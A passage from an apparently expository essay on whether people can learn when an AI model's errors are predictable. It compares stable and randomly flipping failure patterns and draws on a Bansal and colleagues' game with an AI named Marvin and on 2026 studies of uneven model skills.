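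People can also partly learn where a model fails when its failures are unstable. Suppose Model C's 10 hopeless inputs and 20 uncertain ones are all of one kind, and no other inputs are of that kind. The model then fails on two-thirds of them in an average run. A user who has learned to check every answer of this kind will earn the full $2.80 at Marvin's prices, even though they can't predict which of the uncertain answers will be wrong.

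*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues in economic terms that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't infer how reliable it is on the task in front of them. Stringham and colleagues' results suggest that this problem may grow as models improve, since GPT-4o had fewer weak skills than GPT-3.5-turbo, and a smaller share of its errors fell within those skills.

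No study appears to have tested directly whether people can learn how often a model fails on a kind of input equally well when the same inputs always fail and when each input sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error. The closest test is the version of Bansal and colleagues' game in which Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others. The failure rate for each kind of object was fixed, but Marvin could succeed on an object in one round and fail in another on one that looked the same to the player.

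Players did badly in that version, but the researchers recorded only their choices. A player might have roughly learned both failure rates and still thought an average gain of 1 cent too small to bother accepting answers. The game also had no version with the same two failure rates in which the model always failed on particular objects that the player could recognise. Comparing the two versions would show whether the flipping itself makes a model's weaknesses harder to learn.
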